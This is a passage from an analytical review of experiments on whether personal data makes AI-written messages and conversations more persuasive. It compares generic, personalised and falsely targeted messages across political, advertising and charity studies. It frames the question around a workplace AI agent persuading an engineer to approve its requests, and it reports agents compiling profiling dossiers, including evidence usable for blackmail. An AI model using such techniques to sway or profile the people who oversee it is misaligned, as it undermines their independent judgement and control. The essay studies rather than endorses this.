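These projections count someone as persuaded if their rating rises from 2.98 to 3.01, although their political views may not have changed. The figures also seem too large for the AI-written adverts. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.26, as they did in later experiments with a similar scale, moving 2,490 people past the midpoint takes a shift of about 0.08 points, which fits the effect of the human-written adverts. The same calculation with ChatGPT's smaller effect gives roughly 900 people.

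A sender without personal data could also reduce the typical mismatch between advert and reader by writing for someone of average openness. If openness follows a bell curve among both people and adverts, an advert picked at random is typically about 0.95 standard deviations away from its reader. An advert of average openness is typically only 0.67 away, which is nearly a third less.

### Political messages with a generic baseline

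Two political experiments included a generic message, and neither found an overall gain from personalisation. Hackenburg and Margetts tested all four conditions and found the following effects, in percentage points relative to people who read no message.

| Issue | Generic | Personalised | Falsely targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
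| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, personalised messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.226). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.8 points, so an average gain from personalisation of more than about one point is unlikely for this model, these traits and these issues. The generic message was significantly better on China and NATO. No message had much effect on renewable energy, possibly because most participants already agreed with the position the messages argued for.

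Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to use the reader's attributes to select its arguments, tone and style, so it could not ignore the data and write a generic message. The negative results on China and NATO therefore measure how badly it used the data. A sender who tested both personalized and generic messages could have kept the generic ones for those two issues. But the results still count against the assumption that a model with more information about its reader must be more persuasive.

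Using more attributes did not reliably help either. Each additional attribute added an average of 0.13 points to the effect (p = 0.20), so even if that estimate is right, going from one attribute to nine would add only about a point. No single attribute worked significantly better than the others. People aged 46 or over responded more to personalised messages than younger people did, but this is weak evidence of an age difference because the researchers also checked for differences by gender, education, party, political engagement and religion and found none.

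Argyle and colleagues ran two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration (1,862 participants) and one on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom (1,819). GPT-4 argued against the view each participant had expressed at the start. For the personalised message, it also received the participant's answers about age, religion, income, occupation, party and other characteristics. Just over 300 people read each kind of message in each experiment.

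Generic and personalised messages shifted attitudes by roughly the same amount, about 2.5 to 4 percentage points across the study's treatments. Argyle and colleagues write that they could have detected a difference of 2 points or more, but a smaller difference could still be a large share of the effect. If a generic message moves people by 3 points and a personalised one by 4, personal data has made the sender a third more persuasive, and this design could well miss it. The experiments are evidence against the large gains that theories of tailoring had led people to expect, but they don't rule out modest ones.

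Argyle and colleagues also examined what GPT-4 changed when it personalised messages. They converted the messages into vectors, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and found that personalised and generic messages formed separate clusters. They then had GPT-4o summarise each message's main argument in one sentence. The vectors for these sentences overlapped almost completely, so GPT-4 had mostly changed the presentation and kept the same argument.

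The researchers wanted the arguments to be similar across messages so that differences in argument quality could not distort the comparison, but this also limits the test. In the invented example of the engineers, all the gain came from giving some people an argument about speed and others an argument about reliability. An agent that wrote about speed to everyone, in a tone suited to each reader, would lose most of that gain.

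Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best case for a position may rest on features of the issue that appeal to almost everyone. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support from two studies comparing adverts written by AI and by human experts. In one, the adverts were written for a given personality, and participants chose the AI's 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In the other, the adverts used general principles such as authority and scarcity, and participants chose the AI's 59.1% of the time. The two studies used different kinds of adverts and neither compared personalised with generic ones, so they show only that AI's advantage over people was clearer when writing for a general audience.

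### The dispute over what counts as a fair test

In a letter to the journal, Teeny and Matz objected to Hackenburg and Margetts's use of simple demographics and argued that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages enough. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the second point in their published reply. They had asked readers what sort of person would find the message persuasive, and readers of personalised messages were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of generic ones to answer "somewhat similar" to themselves.

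One reason may be that the researchers told GPT-4 not to mention the reader's attributes or make it obvious that it was adapting the message. Argyle and colleagues gave a similar instruction, as did Matz and colleagues in their last sub-study. Hiding the tailoring is realistic for a political campaign, since voters dislike being targeted. A workplace agent has less reason to hide what it knows, because a colleague would also mention last spring's outage when asking for approval. These experiments did not test messages that openly use what the sender knows.

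Hackenburg and Margetts also denied concluding that personalisation does not work. They had described their result as a probable lower bound and expected better models or methods to find effects they had not found. In the reply, they claimed only that microtargeting with the models of the time was not guaranteed to help and might need richer data. They added that their experiment measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies cited against them.

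The two sides therefore disagreed less about the result than about whether anyone should have expected it. Teeny and Matz's view that psychological data would do better was plausible, but there was little evidence for it. Matz and colleagues had first planned to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile for their last sub-study, but dropped the idea because ChatGPT wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness instead of combining them into one appeal. In May 2026, Kellogg Insight's account of Teeny's work noted that most research still targeted a single trait.

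Richer data on people's traits may not help if tailoring displaces a message's substance. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. Among 189 Chinese participants, matching messages to personality had an effect for only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, flu vaccination and conscientiousness. The smartwatch advert for open people called the watch "a creative extension of your individuality". Participants as a whole preferred the advert for less open people, which mentioned health data, calls and payments.

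When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 which product features every version had to cover, matching effects appeared for more traits and topics. Some framings still worked best for everyone, such as an extraverted one for a music festival. These experiments included no generic messages, but they suggest why GPT-4's messages about China and NATO were less persuasive when it had personal data. When it adapted a message to a type of person, it may have dropped arguments that would have convinced almost anyone.

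### Donations to charity

Caffier and colleagues ran their test of charity appeals twice, with 658 and 642 participants. Each participant read six short posts for cancer charities, three by GPT-4.5 and three by people, and could share a small bonus among the charities. Of the three posts from each source, one was personalised, one was generic and one was falsely personalised.

In the first experiment, personalised posts did not raise donations compared with generic posts, but falsely personalised posts lowered them. Among people who donated, personalised posts received 3.8 percentage points more of the money than falsely personalised posts (95% interval 0.3 to 7.3).

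False personalisation reduced donations in the first experiment. In the second, falsely personalised posts did about as well as generic ones, and truly personalised posts did better than both. Among donors, truly personalised posts received a share of the donated money 7.2 percentage points larger than generic posts did (2.3 to 12.2).

These figures combine posts by people and posts by AI, but the researchers used the same AI posts in both experiments and changed only the human writers. The first experiment used students and graduates with training in behavioural science, who wrote for many kinds of people. The second used ordinary Americans, who wrote for people like themselves and could win a bonus for the most effective posts. Caffier and colleagues think this closer match between writers and readers probably explains why personalisation did better in the second experiment.

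If so, the gain is evidence about people who know their audience, and GPT-4.5 may have contributed little to it. This is uncertain because the effect of personalisation did not differ significantly between human and AI posts. The money was also a small bonus, and the six charities competed for it on one page, so a more persuasive post could take money from the other charities without raising the total.

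The ratings show a clearer difference between AI and human writers. In both experiments, participants rated AI posts written for the wrong profile as less persuasive than generic AI posts, by about a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment. False personalisation did not significantly change the ratings of human posts. GPT-4.5 may have followed the profile more closely than the human writers did, so a wrong profile would make its posts less persuasive by a larger amount.

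### Warning people about tailored messages

Telling people that a message is personalised might weaken any effect the personalisation has. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, by Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, tested this in three experiments with 666, 432 and 669 participants. The researchers used real political adverts from Facebook, written by people, and had a language model judge how well each one suited open or less open readers.

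They recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness. Each participant rated five adverts that did not match their personality, five that did, and five matching adverts behind a warning that they had to close first. In the later experiments, the warning stated that the advert's style seemed tailored to appeal to them and that this was probably microtargeting. The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale.

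| Experiment | Mismatched | Matched, with warning | Matched, no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| 2a | 2.59 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 2b | 2.65 | 2.76 | 2.84 |

Matching raised ratings by about 0.15 to 0.2 points, and most of that advantage survived the warning. The warning had a statistically significant effect only in the last experiment, where it reduced the advantage by 0.063 points. Carrella and colleagues consider even this reduction too small to matter because it is below 0.126 points, their threshold for a negligible effect. But the experiment does not show that the warning was useless. The matching effect was only 0.171 points, so the warning removed more than a third of it, and the confidence interval for the reduction extends to about two-thirds of the matching effect.

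Matz and colleagues had found something similar in sub-study 1b. They told some participants that GPT-3 had written the adverts, and others that it had also tailored them to different personalities. Neither disclosure significantly changed how strongly people preferred the advert that matched their personality.

This is not very surprising, because an advert for a quiet holiday can still appeal to a quiet person who knows why they received it. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some participants may have read the warning as confirmation that the advert suited them. They also point out that participants knew the researchers were using their answers to an earlier survey, which may have seemed more acceptable than covert profiling. Because the experiments compared matched adverts with mismatched ones, they cannot show whether a warning would reduce a personalised message's advantage over a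 good generic one.

### Why the results differ

Researchers still cite these experiments both for and against the value of personalisation. In 2026, Kellogg Insight wrote that the common theme of research on the subject was that personalised messages performed better, while *Sensed but Not Told* noted that large studies had found personalisation added little over strong generic prompts. Much of this disagreement comes from what the personalised messages were compared with. Most of the positive results come from the experiments of Simchon and colleagues and Carrella and colleagues, and the first six of Matz and colleagues' sub-studies, none of which included a generic message.

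The other experiments allow ten comparisons between personalised and generic messages: two products for Matz and colleagues, four issues for Hackenburg and Margetts, two for Argyle and colleagues, and donations in each of Caffier and colleagues' two experiments. Personalised messages did significantly better in two (the Rome advert and the second charity experiment) and significantly worse in two (China and NATO). There was no reliable difference in the other six. The comparisons vary greatly in size and method, so this count is only a rough guide, but it does not suggest a general advantage for personalisation.

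The outcome measure explains less, because studies that use ratings can err in either direction. Ratings can exaggerate the benefit when people find a message well suited to them without changing their minds. In sub-study 3c, matching raised ratings without significantly affecting how much people would pay. In the second charity experiment, however, personalisation increased donations and left ratings unchanged.

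It is hard to tell how much the choice of traits matters, because traits varied together with topics. Matz and colleagues paired personality with consumer products in the sub-study that had a generic message. Both political experiments with a generic message used mainly demographics and measured attitudes to policy. People can want a weekend in Rome for different reasons, such as the nightlife or the museums, so an advertiser can benefit from knowing which. The reasons that persuade people to support sanctions may vary less. The success of the Rome advert could therefore be due to the trait, the topic or the use of ratings. The charity result does show that using demographics can work.

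To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to give a model both demographic and psychological data about the same people, include a generic message, and measure changes in attitude or behaviour on several topics. The single-message experiments described here did not do this.

### What later work tested

Later studies did not always fix the baseline problem. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) compares models at different stages of training and refers to a consensus on the "decisive role" of personalisation, citing the 81.2% increase in odds from Salvi and colleagues. That figure, however, compares GPT-4 with a human opponent. In the 2026 experiment, every model receives the reader's profile, and only the control group reads a text without personalisation, which is also neutral. This design can show which model persuades best, but it cannot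 isolate what the profile adds.

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) used people's own writing instead of survey answers. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, they tested 36 set-ups in which a version of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, wrote replies to toxic comments on Reddit. Some set-ups gave the model ten of the commenter's earlier posts, and others gave it a summary of twenty. People rated the replies from a few simple set-ups that combined the conversation with the commenter's history as more persuasive than generic replies. Several other set-ups made the replies worse.

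Comment histories resemble what a workplace agent can read more closely than a list of demographics does. However, Cima and colleagues used crowdsourced ratings, which measured how persuasive the replies seemed to other people but could not show whether the commenters themselves would have changed their minds.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most experiments on AI persuasion still use generic messages, often a single text that participants rate once. Hackenburg and Margetts had suggested that personalisation might have a larger effect in a dialogue, where a model can respond to what a person says. Salvi and colleagues tested this idea early on with debates, and much of the later research also used conversations.

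## Experiments in which people converse with an AI

In a conversation, people reveal information about themselves that a model can use to persuade them. If someone objects that a policy costs too much, the model can answer that objection even without other data about them. A generic conversation is therefore a stronger baseline than a generic message, because personal data has to add something to what people reveal by talking.

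### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers then paired each of them at random with another participant or with GPT-4, and gave each pair one of 30 propositions to debate, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They also assigned the sides at random, so many people had to argue for something they did not believe.

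Each debate had an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion, with three or four minutes for each. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's six traits, and GPT-4's prompt included an instruction to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more persuasive. The table shows the odds of higher agreement with the opponent after the debate, relative to the odds for participants who debated a human without access to their personal data.

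| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Giving GPT-4 six simple facts about a person raised the odds of persuasion by about 49% compared with GPT-4 without those facts (odds ratio 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49). The same facts gave human debaters no detectable advantage, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to read and use them.

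The estimate is very imprecise. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the p-value for the comparison is 0.04. A 95% interval for the odds ratio, calculated from that p-value, runs from roughly 1.02 to 2.2, so the true benefit could be anything from almost nothing to more than a doubling of the odds. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because an estimate from so few people has to be large to reach significance.

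GPT-4 without personal data did not persuade people on average. Participants tended to end up more convinced of the side they had just argued in every condition except the one with a personalised GPT-4. Salvi and colleagues link this to earlier findings that people's views harden when they express them. Some of the gain from personal data may therefore have come from preventing this hardening. If so, that part of the gain would matter less for someone who only reads a request without arguing against it.

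The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, or at most six in the whole debate. This limit put the generic version at a disadvantage, because it had to choose one or two arguments without information about which would suit the reader. It also made the baseline weaker than the most persuasive generic case GPT-4 could have made.

Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in style between the two versions of GPT-4 and suspect that the personalised version raised different issues. In Argyle and colleagues' single messages, GPT-4 instead kept its argument and changed the presentation, and they detected no gain from personalisation. Both results would make sense if personal data helps mainly with choosing an argument, as it does for the invented engineers.

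The researchers sorted the propositions into three groups by how strongly a separate sample felt about them. Personalised GPT-4 had a significant advantage over human debaters on propositions that drew weak or moderate opinions, but not on those that drew strong ones (+64.2%, interval −14.7% to +216.1%). The estimate for strong opinions is still large, and each group contained only a third of the debates, so the advantage may well exist there too. This analysis also compares personalised GPT-4 with humans, so it does not show whether personal data is less useful when opinions are strong.

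There has been little other evidence to check these findings against. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* includes 12 estimates of how AI compares with human persuaders, and only the one from Salvi and colleagues' experiment involved personalisation.

### Three ways of personalising a political conversation

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a far larger test, consisting of three experiments with British adults. The paper originally gave the number of participants as 76,977, but *Science* issued a correction concerning the sample size in February 2026. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position. Participants rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and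 after the conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the models could write at length.

The preprint *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes three ways the researchers personalised these conversations. The simplest was to add the participant's initial rating and their written explanation of it to the model's prompt.

In the second method, the researchers further trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with data on the participant. The data included their initial rating and explanation, and nine other facts such as age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.

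The third method used a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's replies. The researchers trained this model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. Each time a participant wrote a message, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. In the personalised version, the reward model also had the participant's data, so it could favour a reply that suited that person. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues had chosen among video adverts in a similar way, but a chatbot can draft new options at every turn.

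Averaged over all three methods, personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The effect is probably real, because the interval excludes zero, but it is less than a twentieth of the 9.4 points by which the average conversation moved people. The table compares personalisation with other changes the researchers tested.

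| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 |
| Prompt to supply information, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Conversation with GPT-4o, compared with one 200-word message | 2.94 |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5, compared with one 200-word message | 3.60 |

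An instruction to persuade with facts and evidence added about five times as much persuasive power as personal data did, and anyone can give it without knowing who the reader is. It worked better than every other strategy the researchers tried. Two of those strategies, moral reframing and deep canvassing, are forms of tailoring. Moral reframing bases the argument on the person's values, and deep canvassing draws out the person's views before arguing. Both worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

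The comparison is slightly biased against personal data, because the instruction to supply information also made models less accurate. With the newer version of GPT-4o, the share of claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. However, the information does not seem to have been persuasive because of false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction.

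### Why the two results differ

In a simpler analysis, Salvi and colleagues found that personalised GPT-4 outperformed human debaters by 0.36 on their five-point scale, or 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Personal data accounts for about two-thirds of this lead in log odds. If the same share holds on the rating scale, personal data added about 6 points, more than ten times the gain in the British experiments.

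Chance could explain much of this. If the final ratings of people who start with the same opinion typically vary by 15 to 25 points, a gain of 0.43 points corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.03 to 1.05, which is just inside the interval of 1.02 to 2.2 for Salvi and colleagues' result. The two studies are therefore compatible only if the smaller one greatly overestimated the effect.

The gain may also really have been larger in the debates, because the generic version of GPT-4 had so little information about the people it debated. People who argue for an assigned side reveal little about what they think. The British participants discussed their own opinions, so a model without their data could learn much of the same information from their replies. It could also make many arguments. In the invented example, an agent that can write at length can tell every engineer about both speed and reliability,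 so it hardly needs to know which one she cares about.

Differences in the data are a less likely explanation for the smaller gain in the British study. Two of its three methods used more facts about each person than Salvi and colleagues did, and all three used the person's own reasons. Neither study gave a model personality scores or a long record of someone's messages, so neither tested Teeny and Matz's prediction about richer psychological data.

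Another set of experiments shows how easily personalisation can be wrongly credited with persuading people. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes four experiments by Lin and colleagues on political persuasion. In the first three, the chatbot tailored its answers to participants' stated political preferences, and a post hoc analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. In the fourth, the researchers added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and found no significant difference between the groups.

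The British result is generally the better guide to conversations in which people say what they think and the model can answer at length. Many requests for approval involve less discussion. An engineer may read three lines from an agent and click a button without writing anything, which is closer to the conditions in which GPT-4 seemed to benefit from personal data.

### Why AI out-persuades experts

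If personal data adds so little, something else must explain why AI persuades so well in conversation. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's views on British policy issues. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them for about eight hours. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

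AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They gave about 15 pence more after talking to Claude than after talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, the debaters made about 54% more factual claims per conversation but were still 4.1 points less persuasive than the AI. In another condition, the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. The difference in persuasiveness between the limited AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval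 −1.7 to 1.6).

Without the limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits reduced the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. They also lowered people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points, but lowered ratings of how well understood they felt by only about 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

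This is strong evidence that the volume of information matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the researchers changed length and speed together. A longer message can also explain a point better, and people may have had less time to think of objections to a fast, dense argument.

Personal data does not seem to have contributed to the AI's lead. In the three experiments on attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues prompted every model to persuade by supplying information, and they describe no condition in which a model received a profile of the person. The human persuaders' results also count against tailoring as the explanation. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

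One explanation the researchers offer is that a persuader who makes many claims is more likely to hit on the argument to which the listener is most receptive. If so, a long message partly substitutes for personal data, and the data should add more to persuasion when messages are short. The researchers could have tested this by giving a profile to some of the slowed, shortened models, but they did not.

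The AI's lead over humans also varied fairly little between people. It was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. Only people's initial attitude and their prior knowledge of the issue reliably changed it. The lead was 5.4 points among more knowledgeable participants and 7.0 points among less knowledgeable ones.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

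### Answering a person's own reasons

In the best-known experiments of this kind, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A GPT-4 model then relied on each person's own explanation to argue against the theory. The conversations reduced belief by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, which are very large effects for a brief intervention.

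The definition of personalisation used so far covers these conversations, because the model uses information about the recipient to shape its message. But a person's reasons for their view differ from their age or personality, because the reasons are part of the dispute and any competent opponent would have to address them. Someone who doubts the moon landing because the flag seems to wave needs the same explanation of the flag whatever their age or party. They have also chosen to reveal their reason and expect an answer to it.

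In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated which parts of the conversations reduced belief. In their first experiment, with 1,290 participants, they changed one feature at a time and measured how far belief fell on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original format | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
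| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The other differences could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to detect changes of less than about 6 points. In a second experiment, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, a full conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message by 11.8, compared with 1.4 for a conversation about an unrelated topic. The researchers estimate that the single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect (58% to 101%), after adjusting for initial belief and the unrelated conversation.

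These results show that facts matter, but they don't show how much more persuasive facts are when they answer the person's own reasons. Every version that argued against a conspiracy theory started from the participant's account of it. When the model was told to avoid evidence and reasoning, it could no longer rebut that account point by point, so the instruction removed factual and tailored content together. To separate the two, the researchers would have to show some participants the best general case against the same theory, written without information about why they believed it.

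The short replies halved the length of the conversations and cut the number of factual claims from about 26 to 18, apparently without making the conversations less persuasive. In the policy conversations, by contrast, the AI lost a large part of its effect when it had to write less. Relevance may explain the difference, since a few facts may be enough if they answer exactly what a person believes. But the number of claims also fell much less here than in the policy conversations, and the AI did not have to write slowly.

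The estimate of what personal data adds depends heavily on whether such answers count as personalisation. If they do, personalisation accounts for part of the advantage of conversations over single messages, which was 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 for GPT-4.5. These figures overstate the effect of tailoring, because a conversation also gives the model more time and more words. If such answers do not count, the relevant figure is the 0.43 points that personal data added to a conversation already under way.

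The second reading is more useful to the engineer reviewing an agent's request. She wants the agent to answer her objections, and she knows what she has told it, but she cannot easily see whether it has also drawn on two years of her messages to colleagues. The British experiments come closest to measuring the value of such extra data, although they used a short survey rather than a long record. Giving a model a person's reasons in advance added less than a point, perhaps because people mention their reasons anyway once they start talking.

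### Explanations that refer to a person's background

Yazan and colleagues tested a form of tailoring that users of commercial chatbots may recognise, in which the assistant explains things in terms of the user's job or hobbies. They asked 407 British participants about their work, studies and interests, then described a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting aside a budget for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

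They then talked to an assistant that ran on GPT-5.4 and argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same prewritten counterarguments with everyone. It told half of the participants that it would explain these arguments in terms of their background, and it added suitable analogies and terminology. It also used a warm tone, with greetings, praise and emojis, for half of this group and half of the others.

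The plain, neutral assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only the personal references or only warmth made it about 7 points less persuasive. With both, it was 3.6 points less persuasive than the plain version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In most of the single-message experiments, researchers had told the model to hide its tailoring. Here the assistant drew attention to it, which may have looked like an attempt to influence people. Yazan and colleagues also suggest that the analogies diluted the argument, because they made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the harm from personal references was no longer significant. But length can't explain everything, because the references added about as many words in the warm version and did no harm there. People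 may also find it odd when a neutral assistant suddenly mentions their hobbies.

None of this measurably affected the decisions. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. The assistant apparently persuaded many people to go against expert advice without knowing anything about them, but the stakes were imaginary and there was no control group that decided again without talking to the assistant.

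The experiment is a good test of personal framing because it has a generic baseline and holds the arguments constant. But holding them constant means it provides little evidence about an agent that uses personal data to choose its arguments. Such an agent might offer a recovery plan to an engineer who handled an outage in the spring, and the plan would be relevant to her decision in a way that an analogy drawn from her hobby would not.

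### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

The smallest experiment produced the most striking gain. In *Sensed but Not Told*, researchers in Adelaide had 24 people each hold four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participants had chosen themselves. Participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the model received these measurements at every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants did not know during the first two conversations that the model could have access to the measurements.

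While the sensing was secret, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). Across all four conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position with sensing than without it (0.06 to 1.07). Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

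After the researchers revealed the sensing, the difference in ratings shrank to 0.33 points and was no longer significant. Perhaps people discount a message once they know how the sender adapts it, but the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or practice could also have contributed. The disclosure did not clearly reduce the effect on opinions.

The shift of 0.57 would be 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, about 22 times the gain from personal data in the British experiments. It would be surprising if a coarse measure of heart rate helped an AI persuade someone so much more than knowing that person's own reasons did. The study had 24 participants and the interval reaches almost to zero, so the true effect may be far smaller.

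It is also unclear whether the signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive. The model received the measurements together with instructions to adapt, and had neither in the other conversations. In a preliminary test, four judges assessed replies for signs of emotional adaptation. They saw such signs in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both the data and the instructions, but in only 15.1% when it had the instructions alone and 2.8% when it had the data alone. Adaptive replies could still be more persuasive for reasons unrelated to reading someone's state correctly. In the main experiment, for example, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more direct assertions when it had the signals.

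As in Salvi and colleagues' debates, the model could write no more than two sentences at a time. Large gains from personal data have therefore appeared when the model had to be brief, as one would expect if longer replies can make up for a lack of tailoring. But both comparisons also involved few people, and small samples produce exaggerated estimates regardless of reply length. A larger experiment could test whether an accurate heart rate reading makes any difference by keeping the instructions the same and giving the model another person's heart rate in some conversations.

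## What a model can learn about a person, and what longer contact changes

Most experiments so far gave a model at most about a dozen facts about a person and a single sitting in which to use them. A workplace agent may know far more about an engineer and may ask for that engineer's approval several times a day. Using nine attributes instead of one barely helped in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, and personal data made the British conversations only 0.43 points more persuasive, but neither experiment used a long record of what someone had written.

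Good evidence now shows that models can infer a great deal about people from what they write. There is less evidence that these inferences help models choose better arguments, and some of the most striking results come from simulated people.

### What ordinary writing gives away

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested how well a language model could infer people's demographics from their ChatGPT histories. They used complete histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who also reported their own demographics. Of the 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information. They removed the messages flagged as openly stating demographic facts and had the model guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. They scored the guesses with weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that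 penalises both wrong guesses and missed cases and equals 1 when every guess is right. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal about country and gender. A model would learn little more about such traits from two years of messages than from the first five weeks. Less obvious facts may take longer to emerge. Someone's gender or country can show in many small ways, but an engineer may only occasionally discuss how she weighs speed against reliability. A small pilot study, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), suggests that what people share matters more than how often they use a chatbot.

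*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) covers many more attributes, but its results come from 240 synthetic conversations. From each conversation, a model inferred nine attributes on average, or 43% of those on the researchers' list. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it inferred, and one of its three guesses was right for 94.3%. It got about a third of the full list right on the first guess.

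The lower figure is the relevant one for persuasion because a persuader usually has to commit to one message, while a snoop can check several candidates. In the earlier example with types A and B, a sender who guessed right 76.5% of the time would move people by 5.03 points, compared with 5.0 for the generic message. Among the invented engineers, the same accuracy would add about 1.6 points.

An agent with internet access can also look beyond what a person has written to it. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an agent that compiles a dossier on someone from online sources that anyone can query. They asked it intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and locations. AI agents matched professional investigators at one eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate, and their median estimate was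 that a person would have needed 30 hours to do the work.

The agent worked out one man's home address from his family's email domain, which abbreviated the street name and house number. It also inferred programmers' time zones from the records of their code changes, so an engineer's ordinary work could reveal roughly where she lives or when she is likely to be tired.

Little of the information in the dossiers would help an agent argue that a change to some code is safe. In some cases, the agent found evidence of affairs, which a blackmailer could use, but blackmail is coercion, not persuasion. The dossiers show how cheaply an AI system can learn about someone, but Paleka and colleagues did not test whether that knowledge makes the system's arguments more convincing.

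### Drawing out a hidden fact

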